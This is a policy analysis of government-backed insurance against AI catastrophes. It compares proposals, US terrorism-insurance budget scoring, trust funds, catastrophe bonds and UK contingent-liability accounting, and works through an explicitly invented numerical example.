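# Can a State Insure Against AI Catastrophe? Budget Cost, Borrowing Capacity and the Credibility of the Promise

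## What a state would promise if it insured against AI catastrophe

A state that insured against AI catastrophe would promise to pay part of the damage if an AI system caused or enabled a disaster too large for the responsible companies and their insurers to cover. Advocates of such insurance have in mind events such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or an advanced system that escapes its operators' control. States already make promises of this kind for nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and bank failures. Since 2024 several authors have proposed doing the same for AI, but no government appears to have done it.

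An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal liabilities. A state that gives one takes on a *contingent liability*, an obligation to pay only if an uncertain event happens. Schemes for very large losses usually divide each loss into layers paid by different parties. The *retention* is the first layer, which developers and their insurers pay themselves. The *backstop* is the layer the government covers once private insurance and industry funds have run out. The *ceiling* is the most that all the layers together will pay for one event. Victims can't collect for losses above it unless the legislature votes more money.

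People want the state involved because a company can be *judgment-proof*, meaning that it cannot pay the damages it owes. Its victims then don't receive full compensation. The company also has less reason to be careful, since a loss of ten times its net worth costs its owners no more than a loss equal to its net worth.

### Why private insurance stops short

An insurer can promise far more than it holds because its customers rarely all suffer losses at the same time. Suppose a thousand firms each face a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, and a year with more than twenty claims is very rare, so about $200 million is enough to cover all thousand policies. Now suppose that every firm runs the same AI model and the loss comes from a defect in that model. The expected payout is still $100 million a year,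 but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, so it needs fifty times as much capital to cover the same policies.

AI deployment is closer to the shared-model case. More than 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance with 37 co-authors from insurers, brokers, AI companies and universities.

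Insurers also set prices using records of past losses, and AI has few. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists some of the losses and claims so far: 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy; $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, after a deepfake of its executives; a $110 million defamation claim against Google; and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. CSIS attributes all of these to a single failure, a system confidently generating false content, which is a stretch for the copyright case. However they are grouped, amounts spanning six orders of magnitude give an underwriter no useful average. Waiting for more data may not help much. Trout and colleagues point out that the length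 of the tasks AI agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve less capable systems than those in use now.

Private insurers sell little cover for AI risks. OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a press report cited by CSIS, and specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Ordinary business policies are no substitute, because they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Much of the harm in a catastrophe would fall under those exclusions.

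Trout estimates that private insurers could provide about $20 billion of cover if they wanted to. Trout infers this from existing contracts rather than calculating what insurers' capital could bear. The largest single property and casualty policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to the low billions, and some companies hold several, which brings their total to the low tens of billions at most. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but it already backs what Trout estimates at $30 trillion to $45 trillion of other cover. Trout and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private capacity without exceeding it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Trout is the sole author of the first work and lead author of the second, and works for a company that sells AI insurance.

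Trout and colleagues worry about losses well above the line. They use "societal-scale" to mean direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. They compare AI-enabled bioterrorism to COVID-19, which they estimate caused over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. They also warn that a disaster with only about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US GDP by several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out.

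That last estimate deserves some caution because it borrows from models of cyber catastrophe and implies that the economy loses twenty dollars or more for each dollar of direct damage. The ratio was much lower in the historical case that Trout and colleagues use, the September 11 attacks. They put the total cost at about $150 billion in today's money, which is less than three times the $56 billion attributed to lives and property. They add that the recovery could have gone considerably worse without federal intervention. An indemnity would usually pay for the direct damage but not the lost output.

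Trout used accounts from mid-2025 to test whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion bill by themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions, clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because their survival would depend on whether investors put in more money or pulled out. The ranking may have changed since then, but it matters less than the size of the bill. No company on the list could pay $5 trillion, so for a large enough disaster the whole industry is judgment-proof.

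Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Many existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about chatbots that give bad advice, but a market of that size could not absorb a $500 billion loss. CSIS replies that if the optimists are right, a federal backstop would never trigger and would therefore cost nothing. The state would indeed pay out no cash in that case, but it would still carry the risk for as long as its promise stood, even if the disaster never came.

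### Who would pay under the main proposals

Trout's own scheme, proposed in 2024 and revised in 2025, is the most direct. The state would indemnify AI developers against disasters that no commercial insurer will cover. Developers would have to take part, and each would pay a fee in proportion to the risk it creates. Because such risks have no market price, the state would estimate them by surveying experts, including the developers. It would reward honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research.

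A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate, and Trout accepts that the fee then works as a tax on dangerous activity rather than as insurance. After a lesser disaster, the state would have to find the money for claims elsewhere, because fees spent on research do not build up a reserve.

In the other proposals, private money would cover losses before the state's does. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) models its scheme on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that covers nuclear power plants through layers of private insurance, a shared industry fund and government backing. Henson's broad scheme would insure emerging AI-enabled technologies, with health care and self-driving vehicles given as examples of where they could do serious harm. The paper also includes a pricing model and proposals for oversight.

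*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would require private liability insurance only from developers of frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would sell reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against rare extreme events. The proposal draws on federal programs for nuclear power, terrorism, crops and floods. Its pool differs from the one in the nuclear scheme, where the industry's shared money covers severe losses that exceed the private policies.

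Trout and colleagues propose a scheme with more layers. Conventional insurers would cover the first losses. The next layer would be a mutual, an insurer that the AI developers would own jointly, so that each would have a financial reason to watch the others. Catastrophe bonds could add some cover. Investors in these bonds put up money in advance, earn high interest, and lose their principal if the disaster happens. Because the full sum has to be held in a trust, such bonds are expensive, and they make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The government would pay for losses above these layers. In return for promising this in advance, it could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums. It could also share summary results from classified tests of what the models can do.

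CSIS recommends a similar structure but would have Congress prepare it and introduce it in stages. Federal money would cover only losses beyond those covered by industry capital, so that developers and insurers keep a stake in preventing losses. The first step would be to collect data on AI incidents, which is needed to calibrate a backstop sensibly. The statute would also have to define which model failures count, how large the combined loss must be, and which official certifies the event. As a warning on this point, CSIS cites a $1.4 billion dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, which was settled only in January 2024.

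CSIS also sees a limit to the nuclear comparison. The nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors at known addresses, with a single regulator. AI models run inside millions of business processes, and one defect could cause damage in thousands of places at once. Whoever writes the contract would have to decide whose retention pays first, the developer's or that of the company using the model, and the right choice is far from obvious.

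The proposals give few dollar amounts. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues sketch roughly $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but CSIS adds that "the precise figures matter less than the sequencing principle". Trout and colleagues describe the proportions of their own tower as illustrative. CSIS gives no figure for the most the federal government might owe.

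Whether the state could pay gets even less attention. Stetler's feasibility analysis covers statutory authority and which agency would run the program, and Henson's stated concerns are pricing, oversight and compensation. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares possible structures and ranks a government backstop highest for capacity to absorb extreme losses and lowest for near-term political prospects, but it assumes the state has that capacity.

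An AI disaster that ruined insurers' investment portfolios would also shrink a government's tax revenue in the same years that claims arrived, because taxes come from the same economy. Trout and colleagues come closest to recognizing this problem. They describe the US economy as increasingly a leveraged bet on AI, with the leading AI companies responsible for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, and they conclude that no insurer could fully insulate itself if confidence collapsed. Even an insurer with no AI customers would lose on its investments. But they apply this argument to private insurers, and go on to call the government society's insurer of last resort.

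### Where policy stood in late 2026

No AI indemnity of this kind seems to be in force anywhere. In May 2026 *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argued that political momentum was lacking because no AI disaster had yet forced governments and insurers into a joint solution. In September CSIS was still urging Congress to prepare a backstop, and noted that the federal government had no position on whether AI insurance capacity should grow or shrink.

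China has gone further in using insurance as a policy tool. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines calling for specialized insurance and risk-reserve systems in priority technologies, including AI, with pilots in three regions. CSIS describes their purpose as speeding adoption. The state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for generative AI that deals with intellectual property, portrait rights and reputation. A reserve for such claims does not commit the state to pay for a catastrophe.

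The US administration favors liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks both want developers to bear financial responsibility for the safety of their products and argue that existing liability law would do more than new rules, Eastland (2026) reported in October in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. That month the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". The law is unsettled because courts have few precedents on who owes damages when an AI agent causes harm or how much care a developer must take, and because the customer who deploys a model also shapes what it does.

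By November the task force had softened its position. At a White House meeting, its officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report them more freely, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The advice concerns how regulators treat companies that report incidents. It does not address compensation or change an injured person's right to sue.

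Victims who sue an AI developer can recover only what the developer and its insurers can pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurance. The company also disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Companies have legal reasons to list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus, so the warning is not a forecast, but it matches what the insurance researchers found on the insurers' side of the market. Under the policy of late 2026, victims of a very large AI disaster in the United States could pursue the developer's assets and whatever insurance it had. No standing federal promise would cover the rest, although the government might well choose to pay afterwards.

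### An example with numbers

The proposals mostly leave the state's share unspecified, so this report uses an invented example, the *example indemnity*, with invented probabilities. Developers and their insurers bear the first $20 billion of any one loss, which is the most that Trout considers commercially insurable. The state pays up to the next $1 trillion, bringing the ceiling to $1.02 trillion. "Loss" means damage for which victims have a valid claim, excluding the wider fall in GDP. The example assumes that developers have their $20 billion available through insurance or a common fund.

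Three disasters are possible, with at most one in any year.

| Total loss | Chance per year | Developers pay | State pays | Left unpaid | State's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1% | $20 billion | $30 billion | none | $0.30 billion |
| $500 billion | 0.1% | $20 billion | $480 billion | none | $0.48 billion |
| $5 trillion | 0.01% | $20 billion | $1 trillion | $3.98 trillion | $0.10 billion |

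The *expected cost* is each possible payout multiplied by its probability, then added up. In billions of dollars:

(0.01 × 30) + (0.001 × 480) + (0.0001 × 1,000) = 0.30 + 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.88

So the promise costs the state an average of $0.88 billion a year. The three disasters together cause an expected $1.5 billion of damage a year, of which developers bear about $0.22 billion and victims about $0.40 billion. All of the victims' share comes from the $5 trillion disaster. That disaster also adds the least to the state's expected cost, because the ceiling limits the payout to a fifth of the loss. Without a ceiling, the state's expected cost would rise to about $1.28 billion a year.

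The accuracy of these results depends on the probabilities, which nobody has the data to estimate well. If the chance of the $500 billion disaster were 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected cost would rise from $0.88 billion to $5.2 billion.

Actual payments would also differ widely from the average. In almost 99 years out of 100, the state would pay nothing. Over ten years, it would face about an 11% chance of having to pay, and the most probable amount would be $30 billion. In the worst case, it would owe $1 trillion for a single event, nearly as much as the entire surplus of US property and casualty insurers. A fee of $0.88 billion a year would equal the expected cost, but without interest it would take more than 1,100 years to build up $1 trillion. If the worst case came early, the state would have to raise nearly all the money through borrowing or taxes.

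## Terrorism insurance: how the US budget scores a promise to pay

The US government has backed terrorism insurance since 2002 with a promise much like the example indemnity. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, they pulled back from terrorism cover, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) to bring them back. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover. The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance and reimburses them for part of what they pay out after an attack. Official estimates nonetheless show the program making money for taxpayers, and the same accounting could make an AI indemnity look cheap or even profitable.

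### From the attack to the surcharge

The federal backstop applies only after the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies an event as an act of terrorism. The House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) reprints the definition, which covers violent or dangerous acts that one or more individuals commit as part of an effort to coerce the population or influence the government. Insured losses must exceed $5 million, and acts in a declared war don't count except for workers' compensation. No court can review the Secretary's decision, which prevents a lawsuit over certification like the one Merck fought over its war exclusion but also means policyholders can't appeal.

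Many AI disasters would fail this test. A disaster caused by an AI system that escaped its operators' control probably would, because no individual would have been trying to coerce anyone. An attack in which someone used a model to build a pathogen and blackmail a government would pass, but the losses might still go largely uncompensated. The Treasury reimburses insurers only for losses that their policies cover, and business policies may effectively exclude nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

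After certification, insurers pay claims as usual. The Treasury owes nothing unless certified losses for the year exceed $200 million across the industry. Above that threshold, each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business, and the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses beyond the deductible. An insurer with $10 billion in premiums and $7 billion in losses would bear $3 billion, made up of the $2 billion deductible and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, and the Treasury would pay the other $4 billion.

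A cap of $100 billion a year limits what the government and insurers owe together, according to the glossary of the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (Federal Insurance Office, US Treasury Department, 2026). Above the cap, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay. If losses exceed it, the Treasury sets the insurers' pro rata shares, and policyholders collect only part of their claims. After an attack with $500 billion in insured losses, they would receive about 20 cents on the dollar unless Congress voted more.

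In the following years the Treasury gets much of its money back through *recoupment*, a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums that even businesses far from the attack pay. The amount it must collect depends on the aggregate retention, which for 2025 was the lower of about $53.3 billion and the total insured loss. The Treasury subtracts the losses that insurers bore themselves from this amount and must collect 140% of the difference. It may also choose to recover the rest of its payments, with a surcharge of at most 3%.

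Suppose the deductibles of the insurers hit by an attack total $20 billion. If the Treasury collects only the mandatory surcharge, its net gain or loss under the 2025 figures would be as follows.

| Insured loss | Insurers bear | Treasury pays | Treasury must recoup | Treasury's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $24 billion | $16 billion | $22.4 billion | gains $6.4 billion |
| $60 billion | $28 billion | $32 billion | $35.4 billion | gains $3.4 billion |
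| $100 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $24.2 billion | loses $39.8 billion |

The gain turns into a loss at about $63 billion. All of this is untested, because the Treasury has never certified an attack or made a payment under the Act.

### The 2026 bills

Congress designed the program to last three years and has extended it four times. It lapsed for 12 days in January 2015 and now runs to the end of 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 for H.R. 7128, which would extend it through 2034. The bill would also raise the loss needed for certification to $10 million starting in 2029 and set deadlines for certifying an event. The Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide within another 90. If it lacked information, it could extend the review to as late as one year after the damage. Once the deadline passed, it could no longer certify the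 event. A similar deadline in an AI scheme could leave victims without compensation, because investigators might need more than a year to establish which system caused a disaster.

The Congressional Record (2026) for that day contains an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which *scores* bills by officially estimating what they will add to or take from the budget. CBO expected H.R. 7128 to raise spending and revenues by several billion dollars each and to reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The estimate is rough partly because the House considered the bill under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate, forbids floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. CBO has "limited time to review the legislation" in such cases, as it noted in *Legislation Considered Under Suspension of the Rules* (2026), its list for a week in May.

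The Senate's bill, S. 4395, extends the program by seven years without the House's other changes. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on September 28, according to LegiList's bill-tracking page, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). House leaders scheduled it for consideration under suspension of the rules on December 8, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). If the House passes it unchanged, the higher threshold and the new deadlines will not take effect.

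Neither bill would charge insurers in advance. The House Financial Services Committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment from Representative John Rose of Tennessee that would have cut the federal share to 70%, shortened the extension to five years, and required a study of an annual fee. Because the amendment combined all three proposals, the vote doesn't show how many members would have opposed the study alone. It is still a bad sign for AI schemes that rely on Congress to charge developers a premium.

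### How a program with no claims can show a saving

CBO can estimate the cost of a program that has never paid a claim because the estimate doesn't have to be based on past payments. An analyst can list a range of possible attacks, estimate the insured damage from each, and assign each a yearly probability. The analyst then applies the program's rules on deductibles, federal payments and recoupment to each attack, and calculates the expected cost in the same way as for the example indemnity.

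The damage from a terrorist attack is easier to estimate than its probability. Engineers can calculate what a bomb of a given size does to a city block, and insurers know which buildings they cover. But 24 years without a certified attack are weak evidence about how often one will happen. If the true chance were 5% a year, there would be a 29% chance of none in 24 years. For AI, even the damage is hard to estimate, because nobody has mapped which businesses would fail together if a widely used model went wrong.

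*Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020), a CBO working paper, describes the agency's methods for the terrorism program. CBO estimated that the program produces net savings on average. After nearly any attack, the surcharge would bring in more than the government had paid out. The exception is an "exceptionally, and improbably, large" attack, for which the government bears the risk.

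Two rows of the table above show how both can be true. Suppose the $40 billion attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and the $100 billion attack a 0.1% chance (both figures are invented). The Treasury would then expect to spend $224 million a year and recoup $248 million, for an average saving of $24 million a year. It would also have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $39.8 billion. The average includes that loss, but the more likely gain from the $40 billion attack outweighs it.

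The saving depends on future politicians collecting the surcharge. Beider and Torregrosa warn that the government could face net costs if an attack led to policy changes and the surcharge was not used as the law specifies. In the invented example, cancelling recoupment would turn the $24 million saving into a cost of $224 million a year, so even a one-in-ten chance of cancellation would eliminate the saving. The saving is also smaller than it appears, because businesses can deduct the surcharge from their taxable income, which lowers other tax revenue.

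A later Congress might well prefer to cancel recoupment and let the deficit grow. Under current law the Treasury must finish mandatory recoupment by 2029, so after a $40 billion attack at the end of 2027 it would have to collect $22.4 billion in about two years. Each year's share would be roughly 3.4% of premiums in the covered lines, which totaled $327 billion in 2025. Businesses would be paying it while the economy was still recovering.

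H.R. 7128 would move the final deadline to 2036, the last year of the ten-year period that CBO's 2026 estimates cover. Money collected after that year wouldn't count toward the bill's ten-year score, even though it would be worth almost as much to the Treasury.

### Cash, accrual and fair value

CBO scores the terrorism program on a cash basis, which counts expected payments and receipts in the years they occur. *Accrual* accounting records the whole expected cost when the government makes the commitment. It converts later payments into present value, the lump sum that would be worth the same today. *Fair value* is a form of accrual accounting that also includes what a market would charge for bearing the risk.

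The difference between cash and accrual estimates matters when claims take years to settle. Suppose the example indemnity paid each loss in five equal yearly installments, starting in the year of the disaster. A ten-year cash estimate would miss about a fifth of the expected cost, because many payments for disasters late in the decade would come after year ten. An accrual estimate would include them.

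Congress moved federal loans and loan guarantees to accrual accounting with the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990. On a cash basis, a new direct loan looks as expensive as a grant because the repayments come later, while a new loan guarantee looks free because the defaults come later. Under the Act, agencies record the expected lifetime cost of both at the start, using interest rates on Treasury bonds to calculate present value.

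Most federal insurance stayed on a cash basis because the Act covers loans and loan guarantees but exempts the federal programs that insure bank deposits, private pensions, crops and flood losses. The distinction has some practical basis. A guaranteed loan has a fixed principal and repayment schedule, and agencies have records of many similar loans. Insurance losses have no principal to limit them, and losses in one bad year can exceed those from decades of ordinary years. Deciding how many years of future losses to record is also harder when Congress can change the premiums or end the program. An AI indemnity would probably count as insurance unless Congress wrote special rules for it.

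The estimated cost of the credit programs depends heavily on the choice between ordinary accrual and fair value. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers $1.9 trillion of new loans and guarantees. Under the Credit Reform Act's accrual method, they would save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime. At fair value, they would cost it $51.9 billion. The $67.2 billion gap comes entirely from the treatment of risk, since both estimates use the same projected cash flows. Guarantees by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac go from a $12.5 billion saving under the accrual method to a $3.9 billion cost at fair value.

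CBO considers fair value the more comprehensive measure because it adjusts for market risk, the part of financial risk that comes from the performance of the whole economy. Borrowers default more often in a recession, when tax revenue is already low and taxpayers can least afford the bill. An investor would demand extra payment for taking losses at such times. Taxpayers bear the same losses, so a budget that leaves out this extra cost will make the government look better at lending than private banks only because it ignores a risk that they must price.

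Opponents of fair-value estimates reply that if the government's estimates are right, its average payments will equal the expected cost, so a risk charge adds spending to the budget that never occurs. They also argue that a government can spread a loss over the whole population and several decades, which an insurer can't do, and that fair value requires market prices, which may not exist. CBO acknowledges that it could underestimate the risk charge for some programs because comparable assets are scarce.

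The missing prices are the hardest objection to answer for an AI indemnity. The argument about spreading the loss gets weaker as payouts grow. A government could borrow $30 billion after a disaster without much trouble, but a $1 trillion payout might come when the economy was shrinking and many other people needed help. The extra charge should therefore be small for the $50 billion disaster and much larger for the $5 trillion one. Fair value would capture this difference in principle, but without those prices any actual number would be partly guesswork.

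### The example indemnity on paper

The example indemnity has an expected cost of $0.88 billion a year, so a ten-year cash estimate would be $8.8 billion. If developers paid premiums equal to the expected cost, the estimate would be zero. The table compares the cash estimate with the other two measures. It assumes that all payments come at the end of each year, that the Treasury interest rate is 3% and, for fair value, that the market charges three times the expected loss. The interest rate and the market multiple are invented.

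| Measure of ten years' cover | Without premiums | With premiums equal to expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $8.8 billion | zero |
| Accrual, at the Treasury rate | $7.5 billion | zero |
| Fair value | $22.5 billion | $15.0 billion |

A bill with such premiums would therefore score as free under the cash method, even though a private insurer would charge three times as much to take on the same risk. A legislator could truthfully tell voters that the bill didn't add to the projected deficit, but the first payout would add at least $30 billion to the actual one.

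The score is also a poor guide to how much the state might have to pay. If Congress removed the state's $1 trillion limit, the largest possible payout after a single event would rise to $4.98 trillion, but the ten-year estimate would rise only from $8.8 billion to $12.8 billion. The increase in the estimate is small because the payout is weighted by a one-in-ten-thousand probability. A budget office could report the largest payout next to the average, much as some governments disclose their guarantees in financial statements.

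With a recoupment rule, the bill could even be scored as saving money. Suppose developers paid no premiums but the state had to recover 140% of every payout, as terrorism insurance does after smaller attacks. If all the money arrived within the ten years, an expected cost of $8.8 billion would become an expected saving of $3.5 billion. But after the $500 billion disaster, the state would have to collect $672 billion. A 3% surcharge on all premiums in the terrorism program raises less than $10 billion a year, so collecting that much would take nearly 70 years. AI developers are a much narrower group to charge, and some might be bankrupt by then.

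### Why a trust fund would not solve the problem

The government could instead save the premiums in advance. In the example, ten years of premiums would bring in $8.8 billion, or about $10 billion with interest at 3%. That is a third of the smallest payout, $30 billion, and about 1% of the largest. Without interest, the fund would need 34 years of premiums to cover the smallest payout.

A private insurer would cover the gap with capital, while the state relies on its power to tax and borrow. Prefunding $1 trillion within ten years would require premiums of about $100 billion a year, more than a hundred times the expected cost. Few developers would pay that voluntarily, and a government mandate would effectively be a tax on AI development.

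How the fund invests its money also matters. Federal trust funds usually hold Treasury bonds. When a developer paid its premium, the Treasury would take the cash, use it for general spending or to borrow less, and credit the fund with a bond. After a disaster, the fund would redeem its bonds, and the Treasury would have to raise the cash through taxes, new borrowing or spending cuts elsewhere, just as it would without a fund. The bonds are an asset to the fund and a debt to the Treasury, so they cancel out across the whole government. The interest on them is likewise paid by one part of the government to another.

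The fund could still be useful. It might give officials legal authority to pay claims without waiting for a new vote in Congress. The government would also enter the disaster with about $9 billion less debt if it used the premiums to reduce borrowing, but not if lawmakers used them for new spending.

To bring in outside money, the fund would need claims on someone other than the government. It could buy shares or foreign bonds, although an AI catastrophe might push down share prices just when the fund had to sell. It could also buy reinsurance from private companies, as the National Flood Insurance Program does, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets*. Reinsurers' payments would be money the Treasury didn't have to raise, but private capacity for AI risks is about $20 billion, far less than a possible $1 trillion bill.

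### Looking for a market price

Even a small amount of outside money could help with pricing. Terrorism insurance is only a partial guide. Insurers collected $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about $3.2 billion a year. But they set those prices knowing the Treasury backed them, and they typically included 30% to 35% of the cover in broader policies without a separate charge. The premiums are therefore weak evidence of what a market would charge for the losses the government bears.

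One cheap option would be to require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters without selling any cover. A regulator could specify a defect in a widely used model and ask each company what it would charge to insure $1 billion of the resulting losses. Regulators already do part of this. The Treasury asks insurers to report modeled terrorism losses, and the Federal Insurance Office has modeled cyber events such as ransomware spreading through an email provider or an operating system. Like a defect in a shared AI model, those events would hit many firms at once.

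The exercise would make insurers examine their own exposure, and the government would learn from a wide spread of answers how little anyone knows. But a company that doesn't have to sell at its quoted price loses nothing by being wrong. It might quote high to make the case for a federal backstop, or copy its competitors to avoid standing out. Trout's proposal tries to address this by rewarding honest answers, though a scoring rule disciplines insurers less than having to pay claims does.

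Catastrophe bonds would provide a price set by investors risking their own money. Suppose the government sold a $1 billion bond whose investors lost everything if an AI disaster caused more than $20 billion in damage. In the example, the chance of that is 1.11% a year. If investors demanded 4.4 percentage points more than Treasury bonds pay, they would be charging about four times the expected loss. The same ratio applied to the whole indemnity would imply a premium of about $3.5 billion a year instead of $0.88 billion. Investors might instead believe that the disaster was twice as likely as the example assumes and be charging only twice their expected loss. The distinction doesn't matter for a fair-value estimate of this bond, because the price includes both the loss investors expect and their charge for bearing the risk.

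It does matter when the government applies the ratio to the rest of the promise. All three disasters in the example would wipe out this bond, but only the $5 trillion disaster would reach the last few hundred billion dollars of the state's cover. Investors would probably charge a much higher multiple for that layer, because they would lose their money in a year when most of their other investments had collapsed too. Some might refuse to sell the cover at any price, and the government would then have to estimate the cost of its largest exposure without a market price.

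## The United Kingdom: how public accounts report guarantees

A government's accounts show what it might have to pay, whereas a budget score shows what it expects to pay. The United Kingdom has rules covering a guarantee from the first proposal to the published figures, and one British guarantee has already gone from large gains to large losses. In 2009 the Treasury promised to cover any loss the Bank of England made on its bond purchases. The Treasury had gained £123.9 billion from this promise by 2022 and has since paid most of it back.

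### From proposal to published accounts

Under HM Treasury's *Contingent Liability Approval Framework* (2023), a British government department needs the Treasury's consent for any guarantee that exceeds its delegated limit or is "novel, contentious, or repercussive". "Repercussive" means likely to create pressure for similar spending elsewhere. An AI indemnity would meet all three descriptions. The Treasury tightened its controls in 2017, and by 2020, when it published *Government as Insurer of Last Resort*, it had recorded about £150 billion of new exposure.

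If an unusual guarantee could cost more than £10 million, the department completes a checklist with the maximum exposure, a reasonable worst case, the average cost of a payout, the probability of one, and the expected cost after any fees. For ten years of the example indemnity, the expected cost before fees would be $8.8 billion and the chance of any payout about 11%. The average payout would be $79 billion, though none of the three disasters would lead to a payout of that size. The maximum exposure would be "unlimited", because the $1 trillion limit applies to each event and the number of events is not limited. If the scheme also had a limit on total payouts, the department could enter that figure instead.

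Credit and insurance specialists at UK Government Investments, a state body for corporate finance, help departments with these estimates. Their unit now also advises on loans and equity investments.

The framework also sets principles that would be hard to apply to an AI indemnity. A department should be able to pay the reasonable worst case from its existing budget, but no department could pay $480 billion that way. It should not indemnify contractors against their own negligence, a rule that would exclude many claims if the Treasury extended it to AI developers. And it should be risk neutral "at the margin", treating a 1% chance of losing £100 million like a 10% chance of losing £10 million. A $1 trillion payout would not be marginal for any government, yet this rule would treat the $5 trillion disaster as a smaller problem for the state than the $50 billion one, because it adds only a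 third as much to the expected cost.

Parliament approves spending in advance through the annual Estimates, but these leave out contingent liabilities because each one is unlikely to lead to spending. The department instead notifies Parliament, without a vote, through a written statement and a formal minute, then waits 14 sitting days before taking on the liability. Commitments under existing statutory powers usually don't need this notice, but novel or very large ones do.

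Once the guarantee is in force, the department reports it in its annual accounts, and the Treasury combines those accounts with the rest of the public sector's in the Whole of Government Accounts. The combined accounts have gaps, and HM Treasury's *Whole of Government Accounts 2024–25* includes an analysis of missing and unaudited data. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent forecaster, may also publish its own assessment, starting from the departments' checklists.

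UK Government Investments' *Annual Report on the UK Government's Contingent Liabilities 2026* (2026) puts the expected cost of the whole portfolio at £268 billion in March 2025. The report also tests the portfolio against a bad scenario and considers which risks might occur together. Nuclear decommissioning and clinical negligence in the National Health Service account for £185 billion of the total. The state will almost certainly pay large sums for both, so the total is a poor guide to its exposure to rare disasters. Ten years of the example indemnity would raise the total by about 3% at most.

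### The guarantee that made money first

The Bank of England set up a subsidiary, the Asset Purchase Facility, in January 2009 to buy bonds and support the economy. Nearly all of its purchases were gilts, which are UK government bonds. The subsidiary borrows from the Bank at Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, and collects fixed interest on the gilts. If it buys a £100 gilt that pays 2%, it gains £1.50 a year when Bank Rate is 0.5% and loses £2 a year when Bank Rate is 4%. Higher rates also reduce the price it gets if it sells the gilt before it matures.

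The Treasury covers all the subsidiary's losses and is entitled to all its gains. According to the subsidiary's latest accounts (Bank of England, 2026), the two were to settle up only when the scheme ended under the 2009 terms. Until then, any gain or loss would appear in the subsidiary's books as an amount due to or from the Treasury, so the subsidiary would never show an overall profit or loss. In November 2012 the Treasury and the Bank agreed on regular cash transfers instead, and payments to the Treasury began in January 2013.

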